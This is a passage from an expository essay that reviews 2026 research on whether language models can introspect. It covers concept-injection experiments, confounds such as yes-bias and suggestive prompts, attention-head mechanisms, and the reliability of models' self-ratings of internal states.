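Δ = [ℓ(Yes) − ℓ(No)] with injection − [ℓ(Yes) − ℓ(No)] without

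Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, Δ for the detection question and Δ for the factual questions had a correlation of 0.999, and their average difference was −0.006, which is indistinguishable from zero. Asking only about injected thoughts would have made the model appear to have an ability it didn't have. So injecting a concept doesn't by itself rule out Morris and Plunkett's worry that an intervention could produce an accurate report even if the state described in the report played no part in causing it.

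Much larger models can have the bias too. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At many of the injection layers they tried, Qwen claimed that another model had received an injected thought as often as it claimed to have received one itself. At one of its best settings, it said in 29% of coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to have received an injected thought more often than it made either of these claims, so it probably does detect some injections, but the raw rate overstates how often.

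Hahami and colleagues avoided the bias by injecting a vector into one of several numbered sentences and asking the model which sentence it was. A general push towards "yes" couldn't help the model answer. With five sentences, and at the best setting for each model, Llama's 8-billion-parameter model was right about 88% of the time, the 3-billion one about 65%, and the 1-billion one no more often than chance (20%). The exact peaks are uncertain, because in another of their results the untrained 3-billion model's best score was 100% with ten sentences, which should be harder. Its average over all settings with ten sentences was only 14.4%.

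Training on this task raised the 1-billion-parameter model's average accuracy with ten sentences from 9.6% to 60.6%. Hahami and colleagues also report that the ability carried over to judging which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, where average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. But a model that ignored the injections would score 50%, so on average the training seems to have removed a tendency to choose the weaker one. At its best setting, though, the trained model got every comparison right.

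Rivera and Africa got stronger results from training. Using small adapters, they reached 95.5% detection with no false alarms, and their models named 71.2% of concepts that were not in the training set. Macar and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models can do more than they show by default.

### Detecting something without knowing what

A report of learning usually names what the model has learned, so we also need to know whether a model that detects an injected concept identifies it correctly. Lederman and Mahowald think it mostly doesn't. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 4 to 54% of coherent replies but named the right concept in only 1 to 14%.

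Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21%. If the models had partial access to the content, their errors should have resembled the injected concept, as when someone who half-remembers "violin" guesses "cello". Instead they tended towards common, concrete and pleasant words. In Lindsey's study, when nothing had been injected, one variant of Opus 4 most often falsely reported "apple" and "elephant".

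The correct guesses need another explanation, since 14% is far above chance with 821 concepts. Lederman and Mahowald attribute them to a side effect of the injection, which makes a model more likely to write the word for the concept whether or not it has recognised the concept. Three further experiments support this explanation.

First, they changed the model's reply just before the question from "Ok." to the concept word, such as "Bread." In Qwen, this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. The visible word never caused a false alarm when nothing was injected.

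They then stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before Qwen began to reply. Detection hardly changed, but with injections at layers 50 to 90, Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often. Stopping early made no clear difference for injections at layers 20 to 40, the range where detection peaked. At these layers, traces of the concept in the prompt's activations may have been enough to make Qwen say the word. But the result is also consistent with Qwen having identified the concept by the end of the prompt.

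The last experiment measured how far into the reply the model's guesses appeared. Wrong guesses came about 12 words in, while right ones came 15 to 43 words in on average, depending on the layer. If the model identified the content when it detected the change, we would not expect right guesses to come later than wrong ones.

This is good evidence that detection and identification are largely separate. Some concepts are still easier to detect than others. Opus 4.1 was most successful with abstract nouns such as "betrayal", and it detected random vectors in only 9 of 100 trials, even when they were scaled to the length of a concept vector multiplied by 8.

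### Injected thoughts and suggestive prompts

Singh and colleagues, whose classifiers matched models' reports about stored beliefs using only two names, found that models could also pass another introspection test by reading the prompt. In the original version of that test, researchers fitted a probe for ethical violations, sorted sentences into two groups by their probe readings, and had the model learn the grouping from examples. The models did well, but a model can learn to separate good behaviour from bad without inspecting its internal state. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before fitting the probe, so that the groups no longer matched the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the larger group.

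They accept that concept injection doesn't have this weakness, but they object that in Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true at the same times, so a correct "yes" can't show which of the two the model detected. To separate the two claims, they ran trials with no injection, using what they call gaslight prompts, which told the model, for instance, that it was obsessed with sushi or that everything was about sushi.

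When the only options were "injection" and "nothing", Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B could tell injected trials from untouched ones, but they also labelled many gaslight prompts as injections. This mistake is understandable, since "nothing" is an odd answer to a prompt that strongly emphasizes sushi. The failure was more serious when Singh and colleagues added "prompt manipulation" as a third option, because none of the four models they tested reliably distinguished gaslight prompts from injections.

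Where they injected the vectors may have contributed to this. In Llama-3.1-70B, detection was best with injection at layer 2 of 80, far earlier than in Lindsey's experiments. A vector added that early may affect the model much as an extra word in the prompt would, and a model that confuses the two at layer 2 might not do so at layer 50.

The Claude models Lindsey tested also had some success at distinguishing injected words from text. He injected a word's vector into the activations for an unrelated sentence, then asked the model either to repeat the sentence or to name the word it was thinking about. All the models did both substantially better than chance. However, each prompt specified which to report, so the models never had to work out where the word had come from.

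Even a perfect score wouldn't establish introspection in Singh and colleagues' strong sense. A program could pass by printing "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size, without representing anything about itself.

### Gate heads and router heads

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a test with these objections in mind. The prompt contains ten labelled words. The researchers inject a vector at one of the words or at none, and the model answers with a label or "none". They score only the first piece of the answer, so the model can't get information from its own output, and they don't need another model to grade the answer.

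Two controls tested simpler explanations. Models rarely pointed to the concept word when it was written in the list without an injection. When a random vector of the same length was injected, accuracy was below chance, so the models weren't simply responding to the size of the change.

To find out how the models produce their answers, Zou and colleagues copied the outputs of attention heads, the separate units within each attention layer, between runs with and without injections. What they call "gate heads", 32 heads in the middle layers, affected whether the model reported any position. One or two "router heads" in a later layer affected which position it reported.

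They then gave the two groups of heads conflicting information. They started with a run without an injection, then copied in gate-head outputs from a run with an injection at one word and router-head outputs from a run with an injection at another. The table shows the models' accuracy on the basic test and their answers when the two groups conflicted.

| Model | Right position, with injection | Right "none", without injection | Conflict: named the router heads' word | Conflict: named the gate heads' word |
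|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% | 38.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% | 37.8% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% | 40.1% | 4.9% |

The reported position clearly followed the router heads. When Zou and colleagues instead reset the gate heads to the values they have without an injection, the models reported a position far less often, even though the router heads still carried the location. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's distinction between detecting a change and describing it, although here the description is a location rather than a concept.

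Macar and colleagues had found a similar arrangement by another method. They describe a model that answers "no" by default. When some of its features respond to a disturbance, they switch off the later features that produce the "no". Lederman and Mahowald's results also point to a default "no". In trials where their models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as it was without an injection, but the late layers then suppressed the "yes". On ordinary factual questions, an injection lowered that ratio, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the effect. A model can therefore deny an injection even though its earlier layers contain a signal that detects it.

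Zou and colleagues reply to Singh and colleagues that a model can detect an anomaly and introspect at the same time. They count a report as introspective if the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it but doesn't merely put it into words. Part of this disagreement is about what "introspection" means. The separable heads are still the kind of evidence asked for by Singh and colleagues, who had argued that behaviour alone could never settle the matter. But the mechanism may be quite simple. Zou and colleagues compare router heads to the heads models use to look things up in a long text.

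The results also come from favourable conditions, because for each model Zou and colleagues used the 300 concepts it had located best in an earlier round. With the digit labels in random order, Llama falsely reported an injection in 87% of the trials without one.

They also compared well-located concepts with poorly located ones to see why the models missed some injections. In the gate heads' main response, the change caused by the injection was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for the well-located concepts. The heads' alignment with that change, which determines how strongly it affects them, differed more, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8. So a model can fail to report a large internal change because the change barely affects the heads that control reporting.

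### What is present and what a model reports

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tested whether locating an injection is difficult. They used saved copies of the open model OLMo 3 32B from different stages of training. They injected a vector into one of nine sentences, asked the model which one, and trained a probe to identify the sentence from the model's activations.

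| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Chance accuracy is 11.1%. Early in training, a simple classifier, or probe, could therefore identify the location, while the model's answers showed no sign of it. Even before training, with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled its labels. In other untrained networks, with a stronger injection and no question in the text, a probe applied 256 tokens after the last sentence still identified the location with 21.5% accuracy, compared with 10.9% for a control.

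The task is therefore possible largely because the architecture carries a trace forward by itself. Training seems mainly to have taught the model to turn that trace into an answer. Rubin and colleagues conclude that success at this task doesn't necessarily mean the model has access to anything less obvious, such as the reasons for an answer.

They also used a very strong injection, four times the typical length of the model's activations, and chose the layer where the released model answered best. When they injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0, with the same relative strength, the released model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%. The comparison also favours the probe, which learned from 288 labelled trials while the model had no examples. After only 8.4 billion tokens of training, the model may not have been able to answer any question of this kind.

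The released base model's success doesn't necessarily contradict Lindsey's finding that base models failed. OLMo had to say which sentence contained a change, whereas Lindsey's models had to decide whether there had been a change at all. Macar and colleagues link the ability to make that decision to later training.

### From an injection to three papers

Reading three papers on soil chemistry also changes a model's activations, but in ways its training prepared it for. Models can detect injections because injections are foreign to them. In the trials without an injection, the released Claude models had just read a paragraph about an unusual experiment, and they reported nothing. A signal that is absent during ordinary reading is unlikely to be the source of a report like "I understand this much better now".

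Lindsey had also explained to the models what to look for. When he removed the explanation and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injecting a concept raised Opus 4.1's share of affirmative replies from 20% to 42%. Only two of 50 replies gave any sign that the model had recognised the concept.

Another of his experiments comes closer to testing a report of learning, because he asked the model about an earlier state. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's own reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called it an accident. When he injected the "bread" vector into the activations before that reply, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations, not only on the text. The answer was also false, since Lindsey had written the word himself. So a report can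 depend on a real internal state and still be wrong about how that state came about.

To adapt the method to learning, researchers could record how a model's activations differ with and without the soil chemistry papers, add that difference in a session without the papers, and ask the model how well it understands the subject. The difference produced by a document about buttons would serve as the sham. If only the soil chemistry difference raised both exam scores and reports of understanding, the reports would depend on something the papers had changed. None of these studies included that comparison.

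### Ratings of states that nobody injected

Some researchers study states that arise in ordinary conversation. In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell (2026) had small models chat with a simulated user and asked them after each turn to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were from 0 to 9. He trained a probe for each state on contrasting replies, then compared the models' ratings with the probe's readings from just before the question.

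The models gave the same few numbers again and again, so he calculated an expected rating from the probability P(i) of each digit:

E = Σᵢ i · P(i)

If a model gives "7" a probability of 60% and "8" a probability of 40%, its expected rating is 7.4. In Llama-3.2-3B, expected ratings correlated with the probe readings at 0.40 to 0.76. Martorell concluded that self-ratings were a workable way to track a model's states.

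The latest version of the paper, by Martorell and Bianchi and now titled *Don't Ask*, reaches a much less favourable conclusion. It covers eight models and 100 ten-turn conversations, and reads the probes before and after the model is asked to rate its own state. Asking for a rating shifts the state that the probe measures, and the rating mostly follows the shifted state. Martorell and Bianchi advise against using a self-rating to measure a state unless it has been shown to track the state as it was before the question.

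Pushing the activations along a probe's direction changed the ratings as expected, so the ratings depend on something internal. But the close match between the probe's readings and the ratings after the question may be partly trivial, because the model is already computing its rating by then and the probe may partly detect the number it is about to give. The probes may also measure the emotion expressed in the text more than any state of the model.

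The ratings were also not specific to the state in question. Ratings of different states rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.23, although the probe readings for those states had a correlation of −0.10 before the question and about zero after it. In six of seven models, the average rating was less closely related to its own probe than to the best-matching of the other three. This comparison is demanding, because a rating equally related to all four probes would fail it three times out of four by chance.

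Martorell and Bianchi also asked a model to rate the user's state. Those ratings predicted the model's self-ratings almost as well as its ratings of "the assistant" did. For focus, the user ratings were better predictors.

Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, distinguished more clearly between themselves and the user, and between different states. But their ratings did not track the state before the question any better. The paper's first version had reported a nearly perfect match for some states in an 8-billion-parameter model.

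The same problems could affect a model that rates its understanding of soil chemistry from 0 to 9. The question brings soil chemistry into the context, and the number may reflect how well the conversation seems to be going. A researcher can test for this by also asking the model to rate its understanding of buttons and the user's understanding of soil chemistry. If all three ratings rise after the model reads the papers, the first is weak evidence of what the model has learned.
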